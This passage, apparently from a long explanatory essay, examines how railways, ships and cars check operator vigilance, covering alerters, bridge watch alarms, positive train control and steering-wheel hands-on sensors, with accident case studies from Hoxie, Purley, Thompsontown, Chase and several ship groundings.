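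At about 2:28 a.m. on August 17, 2014, one of these locomotives led a southbound freight train into a head-on collision that killed its engineer and conductor. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a safety notice to freight railroads, reports that the engineer started the horn a little under five minutes before the crash and left it running for about four minutes. During that time he changed the throttle once, and he did nothing after passing a signal that meant he should prepare to stop. He turned the horn off after a road crossing, and the trains collided 44 seconds later. At the train's speed of 45 mph, the alerter's timer ran for 53 seconds, so the alerter couldn't have sounded before the collision.

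It is unclear how much the wiring mattered. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) counted two intervals while the horn was running when the alerter could otherwise have sounded and, if nobody responded, braked the train. Associated Press' *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash* reports that the NTSB had counted three or more missed warnings. But the crash destroyed the lead locomotive's recorder, so nobody can rule out that the engineer was also resetting the alerter by hand. The FRA could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision.

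The NTSB's final report, *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains*, goes further and attributes the accident to the crew having fallen asleep. The engineer had inadequately treated sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and the conductor had worked irregular hours. The report lists the horn sequencer as a contributing cause. The engineer can't have been fast asleep the whole time, since he turned off the horn after the crossing. He may have woken briefly or acted out of habit, like the engineer at Macdona with his three blasts.

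Safety+Health's *NTSB issues rail recommendations to help prevent reset of 'alerters'* reported that the NTSB had asked the FRA to revise its rules where necessary so that automatic systems could not reset an alerter. The FRA believed its rule already prohibited this. The rule refers to movement of the engineer's horn handle, and in an automatic sequence the engineer causes only the first blast. But the rule didn't apply to locomotives as old as the one at Hoxie until January 2017. Union Pacific rewired the 40 locomotives in the series, which were more than 20 years old, and the FRA urged other railroads to check theirs.

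### The alerter that nobody built

After Sugar Valley, the NTSB wanted an alerter that a half-asleep engineer couldn't reset. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the FRA, asked the agency to explore the design of an "optimum alerter system". According to the letter, earlier alerters had been intrusive or had interfered with engineers' duties, and engineers had often tampered with them. The newer type at Sugar Valley was less of a nuisance, but the NTSB thought it was too easy to reset and suggested research into an alerter that required a "cognitive" response, more than a simple reflex.

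These two complaints conflict. A task that requires thought distracts the engineer from the line, and he may resent it more than pressing a button. The letter didn't say what the task should be.

In June 1993, the FRA told the NTSB that it had awarded two contracts for proposals to modify existing alerters so that engineers couldn't reset them by reflex. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999), the FRA approved money for a prototype and tests, but the contractor withdrew because it saw no market for the device. Railroads were expecting new train protection systems that would stop a train without the engineer. In August 1997, the FRA told the NTSB that it would spend no more on the idea and asked it to close the recommendation. The NTSB did so that November, but it classed the FRA's response as unacceptable. It thought better alerters were still needed because train protection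 would take too long to spread.

By then another engineer had died. On July 2, 1997, near Delia, Kansas, a Union Pacific freight train ran through a siding for nine minutes and 24 seconds, passed the stop signal at the end and hit the side of a passing train. The engineer didn't respond to repeated radio calls from the other crew, and the NTSB thought he had probably fallen asleep in the siding. His locomotive had no alerter. The NTSB now asked the FRA to require a cognitive alerter on every locomotive that ran on lines without train protection, and asked Union Pacific to install them.

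The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) records the replies. Union Pacific wrote in 2000 that the alerters it was installing were already cognitive. It conceded that "the level of cognition is not optimal" but said nobody sold anything more sophisticated, and the NTSB accepted this. The FRA replied that it now required an alerter or a dead-man's control on passenger trains without train protection. This requirement did not cover freight trains, and the NTSB said it was disappointed. In 2002 the NTSB dropped the request because it had concluded that the alerter it had asked for did not exist.

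The reasoning had become circular. The contractor wouldn't develop the device without a market, which a federal requirement would have created, but the NTSB gave up asking for a requirement because nobody had developed the device. The FRA believed that its own public support for train protection had removed the market.

Many freight locomotives didn't have even an ordinary alerter. When the NTSB investigated a collision near Kelso, Washington, in 2003, Union Pacific said that about two-thirds of its locomotives had one. In July 2005 two Canadian National freight trains collided head-on at Anding, Mississippi, killing all four crew members. The northbound train had passed a stop signal, and its lead locomotive had no alerter. The NTSB calculated that the crew had about four minutes between first seeing the warning signal and passing the stop signal. At 45 mph, an alerter would have sounded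 four or five times in that time.

The NTSB now took a more favourable view of the ordinary alerter. It thought an engineer probably couldn't reset one that many times by reflex without becoming more aware. That is plausible, since being woken every 53 seconds makes it hard to stay asleep. But the NTSB cited no experiment, and the engineer at Macdona had worked his throttle and horn over several minutes without noticing where he was. He wasn't responding to an alarm, though, so the cases aren't quite comparable. The NTSB now asked only that lead locomotives have an alerter wherever there was no train protection.

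The FRA adopted something close to this in 2012. Its rule took effect for new freight locomotives in June 2013 and for all lead freight locomotives running above 25 mph in January 2017. The text in force in January 2025 still lets the engineer reset the alerter by pressing a button or moving a control, and doesn't require a cognitive response. CustomsMobile's listing of the regulations still included the section in February 2026. The section's formula is the one Norfolk Southern's alerters already used above 40 mph at the time of Sugar Valley.

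### The watch alarm on a ship's bridge

Ships have a slower version of the same device, which sailors call a BNWAS, for bridge navigational watch alarm system. It tests whether the officer on watch is awake and on the bridge. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a performance standard for it in 2002, with these stages:

1. The alarm stays silent for a set period of between 3 and 12 minutes.
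2. A light comes on at the bridge.
3. If nobody responds within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds wherever the master or a back-up officer is, usually in a cabin.
5. After a further 90 seconds, an alarm sounds for other crew members who could take action. Larger ships may extend this last delay to three minutes.

One press of a button on the bridge resets the whole sequence. Holding the button down doesn't postpone the alarm, so placing a weight on it doesn't work.

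With the timer at its longest setting, 12 minutes, an idle officer gets five prompts an hour, compared with 90 for an engineer at 60 mph. He has less chance to learn to answer them in his sleep, but he can sleep much longer before the next one. At 16 knots, the ship covers 3.3 nautical miles (about 6 km) between his last response and the alarm in the master's cabin.

The larger difference is that an alerter stops the train, whereas the ship carries on at the same speed while somebody gets out of bed, climbs to the bridge and works out what is wrong. The watch alarm relies on a second person, much as the railways at Waterfall and Hinton did. It has two advantages over those arrangements. The master may have been resting while the officer grew tired, so the two are less likely to fail together than Hudson and Edwards were. He also doesn't have to notice the problem himself, since the alarm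 goes off in his room.

### Alarms that were off

A watch alarm works only if it is switched on. On the night of October 12, 2024, the cargo ship *Kairit* left Mukran in Germany for Immingham in England. The chief officer took over the watch at midnight. Some time after five in the morning, while the ship was passing between Sweden and Denmark, he sent the seaman on watch with him to do a routine safety check, then fell asleep in his chair with the watch alarm off. According to the *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025) by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, the master came up to the bridge at 6:50 and found other alarms ringing, the officer asleep, and the ship a mile and a half off course and heading for the Danish cliffs at Stevns Klint. He turned the ship away in time.

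The other alarms on the *Kairit* were ringing on the bridge, where the only person in earshot was asleep. A watch alarm would have sounded in the master's cabin within 13 minutes of the officer's last response. Instead, the master was not alerted until arriving on the bridge, after the watch alarm would have sounded.

The *BBC Marmara*, another cargo ship, ran aground on a small island off the west coast of Scotland at 3:32 a.m. on July 25, 2021. *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, lists the watch alarm and the lookout among the missing safeguards. According to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk*, investigators found that the crew considered the alarm an "inconvenient distraction" and frequently disabled it. The written check on the lookout failed in the same way. The ship's log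 showed a lookout on duty who wasn't there, and falsifying records to satisfy inspectors had become accepted practice on board.

The alarm was also off in two widely reported accidents in 2025. On May 22, the container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground in a Norwegian fjord, a few metres from an occupied house. Its second officer was alone on the bridge and admitted to police that he had fallen asleep, according to The Maritime Executive's *Police Arrest Second Officer Reporting He Was Asleep When Ship Grounded* (2025). He said no alarms had sounded. Prosecutors charged him with negligent navigation.

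A port inspection backed up that part of his story. The Norwegian Maritime Authority found that the watch alarm was off before and during the grounding, as reported in Maritime Danmark's *Flere alvorlige fejl om bord på NCL Salten* ("Several serious faults on board NCL Salten") and The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). That finding doesn't establish who switched the alarm off. But the device is designed to detect a sleeping officer, and if he slept for more than about 13 minutes, a working alarm should have called somebody else before the ship hit the shore.

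The alarm's role in the *Solong* collision is much less clear. On the morning of March 10, 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* off the Humber estuary in England. The *Solong*'s master, Vladimir Motin, had come back on watch at 7 a.m. and was alone on the bridge, with the ship making 16 knots. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* gives the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's interim findings that visibility in the area varied between a quarter of a nautical mile and two miles, and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout.

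Motin testified in court in January 2026 that the watch alarm had been off. Pletschke (2026), in *Waking up to the BNWAS*, a column for the Nautical Institute's magazine, reports that Motin only sometimes used the alarm when he was alone. He explained, "I trusted myself".

His testimony establishes that the alarm was off, but not that it would have prevented the collision. The alarm would have helped if he had been asleep, ill or away from the bridge. If he was awake and failed to see the tanker or misjudged how to avoid it, he could have pressed the reset button every few minutes and still collided. A lookout would have been useful in either case.

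The *Solong* also exposes a gap in the IMO standard, which lets only the master switch the alarm on and off. That makes sense if the aim is to stop junior officers from disabling it. But small ships often have few officers, and the master stands watches too. He then decides whether the alarm that checks him is on. Pletschke, a ship's captain, asks whether ships turn the alarm on for lower ranks and off for the master, and whether the watch officers can get the key or password anyway.

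Nobody knows how common this is. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), a warning to the industry, counted 81 investigations into collisions, groundings and similar accidents since the IMO first mandated the alarm in June 2009. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone at night or in poor visibility, or the alarm had been disabled, or both. The figure doesn't show how many of the 20 involved a disabled alarm, and it covers only ships that had accidents. Pletschke is sure that the alarm has woken many sleeping officers in time, but accident investigators would rarely hear about those voyages.

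## Enforcement: train protection that acts without the driver

Alerters and watch alarms require the operator to respond, and others infer from the response that he is paying attention. A railway can do without this inference because it mostly needs trains to stop at red signals and slow down for curves, which a machine can make them do whatever state the driver is in. The New York subway's automatic trip already worked this way in 1904, braking any train that passed a stop signal. Verifying that a driver is paying attention and enforcing a safe outcome are separate aims, and a device that achieves one may not help with the other.

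The trip suits slow trains because it acts only at the signal, and faster trains need more clear track beyond the signal to stop. British Rail considered the London Underground's version unsuitable for its faster main lines. For most of the twentieth century, many main-line railways compromised on a device that warned the driver in advance and braked only if he failed to acknowledge the warning.

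### Warnings that a driver can cancel

The British version is the Automatic Warning System, or AWS, which British Rail introduced in the 1950s. The Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990) explains how it works:

1. The train passes over magnets between the rails, about 187 metres before a signal.
2. If the signal is green, a bell rings and the driver need not do anything.
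3. If the signal is red, yellow or double yellow, a horn sounds and the driver has three seconds to press a button.
4. If he presses it, the horn stops and a black and yellow disc stays in view as a reminder. If he doesn't, the train brakes.

At 90 mph a train covers those 187 metres in less than five seconds, so a horn for a red signal comes far too late to stop the train before it. The useful warnings come at the earlier yellow signals. A double yellow means the next signal is probably a single yellow, and a single yellow means the next is probably red.

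Pressing the button shows that the driver responded and cancels the automatic brake, but AWS doesn't check whether the driver then slows down. A driver who presses the button without thinking therefore has less protection than one who has collapsed and can't press it.

US cab signals work on a similar principle. The rails carry a coded electric current, and a panel in the cab shows the corresponding signal. When the panel changes to a more restrictive signal, the engineer has to acknowledge it with a pedal. If he doesn't, some locomotives brake the train, but others only make a noise.

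### Purley, 1989

On the afternoon of March 4, 1989, a passenger train bound for London passed a double yellow, a single yellow and a red signal at Purley, south of the city. It hit the back of another train that was crossing onto its line, killing five passengers. The driver, who had 22 years' experience, remembered a green signal some way back, then nothing until he saw the red one at the end of the platform and braked as hard as he could.

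The Department of Transport inspector inferred that the driver had cancelled the horn at both yellow signals without heeding it. This is a good inference because the signals and the AWS equipment were working, and AWS would have stopped the train if the driver hadn't pressed the button.

Four other trains had passed the same red signal since 1984, one because of faulty brakes. One of the drivers told the inquiry that when he ran under a series of double yellows, resetting AWS became "almost automatic". Another had met a series of signals that changed from single to double yellow as he approached. He cancelled the horn at one more single yellow, let the train run on, and then realized this one hadn't changed.

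That driver mistakenly did what had been right at the previous few signals. The horn sounds the same for a double yellow as for a red, and on a busy line most warnings require little or no braking because the line ahead clears in time. Two of the signals before Purley were about 1,100 yards apart. At 70 mph, a driver meeting cautions at that spacing would have to press the button every 32 seconds, about as often as a US alerter prompts an idle engineer at that speed.

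The Purley driver pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 1990 and went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2007, after hearing how often drivers had passed that signal at danger. The accident inspector had already treated the problem as one that went beyond a single driver. British Rail's trains passed signals at danger fewer than 500 times in 1979 and more than 800 times in 1988, though only about 30 a year led to serious accidents. The inspector thought AWS was not worth improving, because a better warning would take about as long to develop as a system that controlled the train's speed. He recommended installing a speed-control system on all fast and busy lines.

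### Thompsontown, 1988

A driver who cancels a warning out of habit may be awake but thinking of something else. On the morning of January 14, 1988, a Conrail coal train whose driver may have been asleep passed a stop signal at Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, and collided head-on with another freight train. Both engineers and both brakemen died.

The coal train's locomotive had a dead-man's pedal and, to its right, a second pedal for acknowledging changes in the cab signal. The engineer had to press and release the second pedal within eight seconds or the train would brake. The NTSB's *Head-End Collision of Consolidated Rail Corporation Freight Trains UBT-506 and TV-61* (1989) reconstructs his last 40 minutes, partly from recordings of his radio. Trackside detectors checked each passing train for defects and announced the result, and the crew had to reply. The alarm times below are calculated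 from the distances and the train's speed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:14 | The engineer replies to a detector within four seconds |
| 7:29 | The next detector announces its result, and he apparently doesn't reply |
| About 7:38 | He slows for a curve |
| 7:48 | Another detector gets no reply |
| About 7:50 | The train passes a signal that requires it to slow to 30 mph, and the first alarm should sound |
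| About 7:52 | The cab signal changes to its most restrictive setting, and the alarm should sound again |
| 7:53 | The train passes the stop signal at about 40 mph |

The automatic brake had more than three minutes to act after the first alarm, but it never did. The NTSB considered whether the crew had disconnected the brake, the brake had failed, or the engineer had acknowledged both alarms without slowing down.

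Conrail insisted that the crew must have disconnected the brake. Investigators found the valve for disconnecting it halfway between on and off with its wire seal broken, but the crash could have done that, and tests showed that the brake still worked with the valve in that position. The brake could also have malfunctioned, but the NTSB found a documented history of trouble on only one of more than 1,400 locomotives, another Conrail engine on which the brake had repeatedly failed. The remaining explanation was that the engineer had pressed and released the pedal in his sleep. Donald Tepas, the sleep expert whose evidence the NTSB also used at Sugar Valley, thought this was possible, particularly if an engineer usually rested his foot against the pedal.

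The case for reflex resetting is stronger here than at Sugar Valley, where the alerter wouldn't have braked in time. But it still depends on ruling out other explanations, because the locomotive's recorder logged only speed, time and distance. Six months earlier, the engineer's supervisor had warned him about keeping a flag stick and an air hose near the dead-man's pedal. The warning suggests that he may have been willing to defeat a safety device, but it doesn't show that he tampered with this one.

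The engineer of the other train was awake. When the coal train ran through the switch, his cab signal changed to its most restrictive setting. He must have acknowledged the change, probably sincerely, because otherwise his train would have braked automatically. The rules required him to slow immediately to 15 mph or less. He waited at least 20 seconds, then braked gently, and was still doing 45 mph about 50 seconds after the change. The NTSB suspected he was worried about a brake that had stuck earlier, or was following Conrail's policy of using the air brakes sparingly. It thought prompt braking would have given him and his brakeman time to get off.

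### Chase, 1987

A year before Thompsontown, many Conrail locomotives had cab signals but no automatic brake to enforce them. On January 4, 1987, three of these locomotives, coupled together and pulling no cars, were heading north from Baltimore on a line that narrows from four tracks to two at Chase, Maryland. An Amtrak train with about 660 passengers was approaching from behind on the next track at more than 120 mph. The Conrail engineer saw his stop signal too late and stopped on the Amtrak train's track. The collision killed the Amtrak engineer and 15 passengers.

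The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988) attributes the Conrail engineer's failure to impairment from marijuana. It also describes a cab in which almost none of the safeguards worked. A whistle was supposed to sound at about 100 decibels if the engineer didn't acknowledge a change in the cab signal. Investigators found duct tape wrapped tightly over its opening, and with the tape on they couldn't hear it over a neighbouring locomotive's idling engine. The bulb was missing from the signal that should have told him to slow down. The dead-man's pedal was disconnected, possibly because he had mistaken its valve for the one that controlled the cab signals.

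The tape doesn't show who put it there. The locomotive had been in continuous service since November, and Conrail's last record of a cab signal test was from December 16. The engineer said he had tested the whistle before leaving and heard a faint sound. If so, he set off knowing it was barely audible. The NTSB concluded that the crew hadn't done the required test. Federal inspectors later found tape on six to eight whistles on other Conrail locomotives.

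In June 1988 Congress passed a law against tampering with safety devices on trains. Conrail's rules already forbade it, but the law made individual employees liable to federal penalties. It covered anyone who disabled a device and anyone who knowingly ran a train with a device that someone else had disabled. The second provision matters because a later crew may need a warning that an earlier one silenced. In 1979 a brakeman on the Union Pacific stuffed a rag into a cab whistle in Wyoming. A different crew later took over the train, ran past a restrictive signal and hit another train, and two people died.

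The Amtrak train at Chase had an automatic brake, but it could not prevent the collision. The train's signal showed "clear", allowing full speed, until the Conrail locomotives ran through the switch ahead. At 125 mph, the automatic system could need as much as 9,000 feet to stop the train, and an engineer using the emergency brake needed at least 5,500. If the signal changed when the train was closer than 5,500 feet, nothing on board could prevent a collision. Protecting one train therefore depends on enforcement on the others as well. The NTSB had been urging Amtrak since the late 1970s to require automatic enforcement on every train on the line, and after Chase the federal government required it.

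After the 1979 accident, Union Pacific added an automatic brake to its cab signals. The train that ran through the siding near Delia, Kansas, in 1997 had one. According to the NTSB's *Collision between Union Pacific Freight Trains MKSNP-01 and ZSEME-29 near Delia, Kansas* (1999), an alarm sounded at each of the last two signals before the siding, and the train didn't brake, so the engineer presumably acknowledged both. No alarm sounded at the entrance to the siding because the cab signal stayed yellow, and the engineer probably fell asleep some time after that. He may well have been awake for both alarms, but acknowledging them was little evidence that he would still be awake ten minutes later.

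### How positive train control works

Positive train control (PTC) does not depend on an acknowledgement from the driver. Congress ordered US railroads to install it after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law requires PTC to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

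The usual freight system works like this:

1. A computer on the locomotive works out the train's location from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels. Some passenger lines use transponders between the rails instead.
2. It looks up that location in a database of the track, which holds the speed limits, gradients, signals and switches.
3. It receives a movement authority by radio, which sets how far the train may go.
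4. It calculates how much distance the train needs to stop or slow down, given its speed, weight, length and the gradient.
5. It warns the engineer when the train is getting close to the point where it must brake.
6. If the train reaches that point and is still going too fast, the computer applies the brakes.

The engineer can't cancel the last step with a button and can avoid it only by slowing the train, which is the purpose of the warning.

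The fourth step is where most of the mathematics lies. Let v be the speed in metres per second, t the delay before the brakes take hold, b the deceleration they produce on level track, s the downhill slope and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second per second). The stopping distance D is then roughly

D = vt + v² / (2(b − gs))

Suppose a freight train's brakes need 15 seconds to take hold and then slow it by 0.15 metres per second per second. The table shows how far before a stop signal the computer would have to start braking, on level track and on a downhill slope of half a percent.

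| Speed | Level track | Downhill |
|---|---|---|
| 50 mph | 2.0 km | 2.8 km |
| 40 mph | 1.3 km | 1.9 km |
| 30 mph | 0.8 km | 1.1 km |
| 20 mph | 0.4 km | 0.5 km |

Each column makes a braking curve when plotted. On level track, an engineer who has slowed to 30 mph one kilometre before the signal is still inside the curve, so the computer does not intervene. If he were doing 40 mph there, it would already have applied the brakes. To give him 30 seconds' warning at 50 mph, it would have to sound the alarm 670 metres before the point where it would brake, about 2.7 km from the signal.

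These numbers are simplified, since real brakes vary with the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. To be confident of stopping nearly every train in time, a designer has to assume worse brakes than most trains have. As a result, the computer will sometimes brake a train that the engineer would have stopped in time.

Designers of engagement checks face the same trade-off between false passes and false alarms, but in train protection the uncertainty is about brakes, which are much easier to study than a driver's attention. For example, in 1980 Amtrak accelerated a locomotive and six empty cars to 120 mph and measured their stopping distance, which was less than 6,900 feet.

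### What PTC leaves to the driver

PTC can't show whether the engineer is paying attention. If he falls asleep while the train is running at a legal speed through green signals, PTC won't intervene, and its record of the trip would look the same as if he had watched every signal. A penalty brake is some evidence that an engineer wasn't controlling the train's speed, but he may only have misjudged it.

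PTC also doesn't cover the whole network. The law requires it on main lines with regular passenger trains and on the busier freight lines that carry highly poisonous gases. In December 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, about two-fifths of the US network. On the rest, trains still generally depend on the crew, with an alerter as the backup.

Even where PTC is compulsory, it can fail at startup or en route, and railroads must report these failures to the FRA. The rules generally let a train continue at reduced speed if its PTC fails en route, with only the older safeguards in place. Suppose that an engineer has a dangerous lapse on one trip in 10,000 and that PTC is out of action on one trip in 100. If the two are independent, an unprotected lapse happens on one trip in a million. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than it was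 for Hudson and Edwards at Hinton, because PTC is no more likely to fail on a night when the engineer is tired.

It is less reasonable when work on the line removes several protections at once. In February 2018 a railroad had turned off the signals near Cayce, South Carolina, to prepare them for PTC. A freight crew left a switch set for a siding, and an Amtrak train ran into the siding and hit a parked train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. PTC was not yet operating there, though a switch in the wrong position is one of the four dangers it is meant to cover.

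A safe speed is harder to enforce during slow movements, because it depends on what the engineer can see. After some signals, a US train may proceed only at "restricted speed". The NTSB's *Collision Involving Three Consolidated Rail Corporation Freight Trains Operating in Fog* (2001) gives the federal definition as a speed that lets the train stop within half the range of vision, up to 20 mph. PTC can enforce the 20 mph limit, but it does not measure how far the engineer can see.

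The difference can be large. In the fog near Bryan, Ohio, on the night of that January 1999 collision, one engineer reported that he could see about 100 feet. He would have had to be able to stop within 50 feet. With the brakes in the example above, that means going slower than 5 mph, even ignoring the delay before they take hold. At 20 mph the same train would need about 400 metres to stop. PTC could still have done a lot of good at Bryan. The train that caused the collision hit the one ahead at 56 mph, and PTC could have cut that to 20 mph, but only the crew could have decided that 20 mph was too fast.

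Railroads have also left PTC off some tracks because trains move slowly there. At Hoboken, New Jersey, in September 2016, a commuter train accelerated to 21 mph as it approached the end of the track, ran over the buffer and killed a woman on the platform. The engineer had undiagnosed sleep apnoea, and the FRA had exempted the terminal's tracks from PTC.

Other dangers aren't in the database. A lorry stuck on a level crossing or a boulder on the rails doesn't change the train's movement authority unless a sensor detects it, so the computer may let the train run into it at full speed.

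After an automatic stop, someone still has to decide what to do next. Britain never installed the full system that the Purley inspector wanted. It chose a cheaper one, the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes trains that pass a red signal or approach certain signals too fast. On August 18, 2006, this system stopped a freight train 35 metres past a red signal, again at Purley. It relied on the driver to find out why it had braked the train. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger, Purley* (2007), he immediately reset the equipment and drove on without speaking to the signaller. He stopped at the next station, Purley Oaks, where the signal had been changed to red.

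### Whether enforcement makes vigilance checks unnecessary

The FRA took a similar view when it gave up on a reflex-proof alerter in 1997. According to the NTSB's 1999 letter, the FRA argued that its work on train protection and fatigue had "superseded the need" for one. But PTC was not running on all the required lines for another 23 years. In the meantime, trains collided at Macdona and Hoxie after their alerters failed to rouse sleeping crews. PTC would probably have stopped both trains.

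Transport Topics' *NTSB Rules Crew Was Likely Asleep During Fatal Arkansas Freight Train Crash* reports that Union Pacific had already installed the trackside equipment for PTC at Hoxie but was still fitting out its locomotives. The NTSB called the crew's fatigue the probable cause and the lack of PTC a contributing factor. One board member, Bella Dinh-Zarr, voted against this finding because she thought the lack of PTC was a primary cause.

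Her position makes sense if the aim is to stop the next train at a red signal. Some engineers will always fall asleep, and no alerter has reliably distinguished them from those who are awake. The railroad can work out limits such as a red signal or a curve's speed limit in advance, and a computer can enforce them without having to detect whether anyone is awake, so PTC is better than an alerter at preventing accidents of this kind.

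A railroad still needs an engineer for safety because it can't work out every limit in advance. He has to handle fog, a lorry on the crossing or a computer failure, and PTC doesn't check whether he is ready for any of them. It may even make him less ready. After Chase, the NTSB thought many engineers had come to depend on their cab signals because the whistle alerted them to changes. But it offered no measurements, and Thompsontown provides a counterexample. The engineer of the Conrail locomotive whose alarm kept failing noticed and reported each silent change in his cab signal.

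The federal rule on alerters makes no exception for freight locomotives that have PTC, so an engineer whose train will stop itself at a red signal still has to keep resetting the alerter's timer.

Enforcement also requires a safe fallback. For a train this is usually to stop, because the rails hold it in place and the signals keep other trains away. A ship has no equally safe fallback. The officer on watch has no movement authority to follow and must judge for himself whether to hold his course or turn for another vessel. If a machine cut the engine whenever it calculated that he had left the decision too late, the ship would keep moving for some distance and become harder to steer. It could still hit the other vessel, or miss it and drift onto rocks.

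## Hands on the wheel: torque sensing in cars

A car on a motorway has no safe fallback either, since stopping in a traffic lane may cause a collision. Carmakers that automate part of the driving therefore rely on a human to catch what the automation misses, and they need a way to check that the driver is ready.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be able to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its main parts are a cruise control that keeps a set speed or follows the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

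The driver of such a car doesn't need to hold the wheel to stay in lane, so carmakers took holding it as a sign of engagement. Moreillon, Tamura and colleagues (2020), in *Hands On/Off Detection Based on EPS Sensors*, call it the most reliable indicator currently available of a driver's ability to control the car, at least for steering. A driver with his hands on the wheel can steer sooner than one with his hands in his lap, but he may not notice that he needs to.

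### How a car infers hands from torque

Most cars with electric power steering already measure torque, or turning force, at the steering wheel, because the motor's help depends on how hard the driver turns. Moreillon and colleagues, who work for the steering manufacturer JTEKT, describe how to get a hands-on signal from the same parts:

1. A springy rod called a torsion bar connects the steering wheel to the rest of the steering gear. Turning the wheel twists the bar slightly.
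2. A sensor measures the twist, and a computer converts it to torque.
3. If the torque is above a threshold, the computer registers hands on the wheel.
4. If the torque falls below the threshold, a timer starts. If the torque stays low until the timer runs out, the computer registers hands off.

The timer prevents false alarms when a driver holding the wheel switches from pushing left to pushing right, since the torque passes through zero.

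Let B be the torque in the bar, D the torque that the driver applies, J the wheel's moment of inertia (how strongly it resists a change in rotation) and a its angular acceleration. Then, ignoring friction,

B = D − Ja

When the wheel is still, a is zero and the bar measures the driver's torque directly. In a parked car, even a hand resting on the wheel produces a measurable fraction of a newton-metre. Cobblestones shake the steering, and the wheel's inertia then twists the bar more than a hand would. JTEKT's software estimates the inertia term and removes it. The company tested the software on cobblestones, and on asphalt while the car steered itself, with a driver repeatedly gripping and releasing the wheel. It detected his hands within about a tenth of a second and their removal in under two seconds, without errors. JTEKT ran these tests itself, at only 20 km/h, and its definition of "hands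 on" required a firm grip.

A relaxed driver is harder to detect. He barely needs to steer on a straight, smooth road, and two hands resting evenly on either side of the wheel pull in opposite directions, so their torques largely cancel. Designers could lower the threshold to catch a lighter touch, but road vibration might then register as a hand.

A weight attached to the wheel can pass because D is the torque from anything that pulls on the rim. The weight twists the bar much as a resting hand does. Moreillon and colleagues wrote that they would not tolerate false passes, and they set their threshold above the errors that the road and sensors could produce. This threshold prevents false passes caused by vibration, but not those caused by an object that produces a real torque.

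The computer could test more actively by using the motor to nudge the wheel and measuring whether it moves as if held or free. Moreillon and colleagues rejected this method because drivers can feel the nudges and dislike them.

### Sensing touch instead

A capacitive sensor responds to touch instead of force. In *Hands Off Detection Requirements for UN R79 Regulated Lane Keeping Assist Systems*, Mousel and Treis describe a flexible mat inside the steering wheel rim. A small current flows from the mat to the car's body. A hand on the rim increases the capacitance (the ability to store charge), which increases the current. A mat with several zones can distinguish the left hand from the right.

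According to Mousel and Treis, BMW wanted such a sensor for its traffic-jam assistant because torque was unreliable at a standstill and on straight, smooth roads. Their employer, IEE, has made one since 2013. *Hands-on detection for steering wheels with neural networks* (2023) uses machine learning, rather than a fixed threshold, to decide from the mat's readings whether the driver is holding the wheel.

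Moreillon and colleagues object that touch sensors add cost and are hard to tune. If the sensitivity is too low, the driver has to cover a lot of the rim with his hand, and if it is too high, a hand near the wheel counts as touching it. They also argue that torque is better evidence of control because it reflects the act of steering. That is a good argument when the driver is steering, but at Level 2 the car steers, so a driver who is supervising it well may have no reason to apply any torque.

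Both companies sell the technology they recommend, but they are probably right about the weaknesses of each other's technology. A capacitive sensor doesn't measure force, so the pull of a weight alone won't register as a hand. The sensor can still detect a hand on the rim when the driver has fallen asleep.

### Reminder, warning, lockout

When the sensor stops detecting hands, the car usually shows a reminder, then sounds a warning, then stops assisting. The table compares Autopilot's timing in a fatal crash at Mountain View, California, in March 2018 with the latest times that a United Nations regulation allows for hands-on lane-keeping systems. The Autopilot times come from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) and apply to a car following another at over 45 mph on a divided highway.

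| Step | Autopilot at Mountain View | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reminder | 3 min | 15 s |
| First audible warning | 3 min 15 s | 30 s |
| Second audible warning | 3 min 25 s | None required |
| Final step | 3 min 30 s: continuous chime, hazard lights, car slows to a stop in its lane | 60 s: emergency signal for at least 5 s, steering assistance ends |

At 65 mph a car travels three and a quarter miles in three minutes and just over a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds. In countries that apply it, the UN rule took effect for new models in April 2018 and for all new cars in April 2021. The United States had no equivalent rule when the NTSB published its report. Tesla told the NTSB that its European cars were designed to meet the UN timings, so the sensor did not prevent earlier warnings.

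Autopilot also had a lockout that switched Autosteer off if a driver received three audible warnings within an hour, and kept it off until the driver restarted the car. But a lockout relies on the sensor to detect lapses, so a driver with a weight on the wheel may never trigger it, and an attentive driver with a light touch might.

Like a US railway alerter, Autopilot accepted other actions as signs of engagement, and its timer restarted when the driver used the turn signal, the cruise-control lever or a button on the wheel. *Tesla Autopilot crash probe report released*, a Cars.com article, describes one such reset before a fatal crash at Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The driver raised his cruising speed about two minutes before his Tesla hit a lorry crossing the road. That reset the hands-off counter, although he could do it without holding the wheel. The speed change does at least show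 that a person was there and awake at that point, which torque alone cannot show.

### Mountain View, 2018

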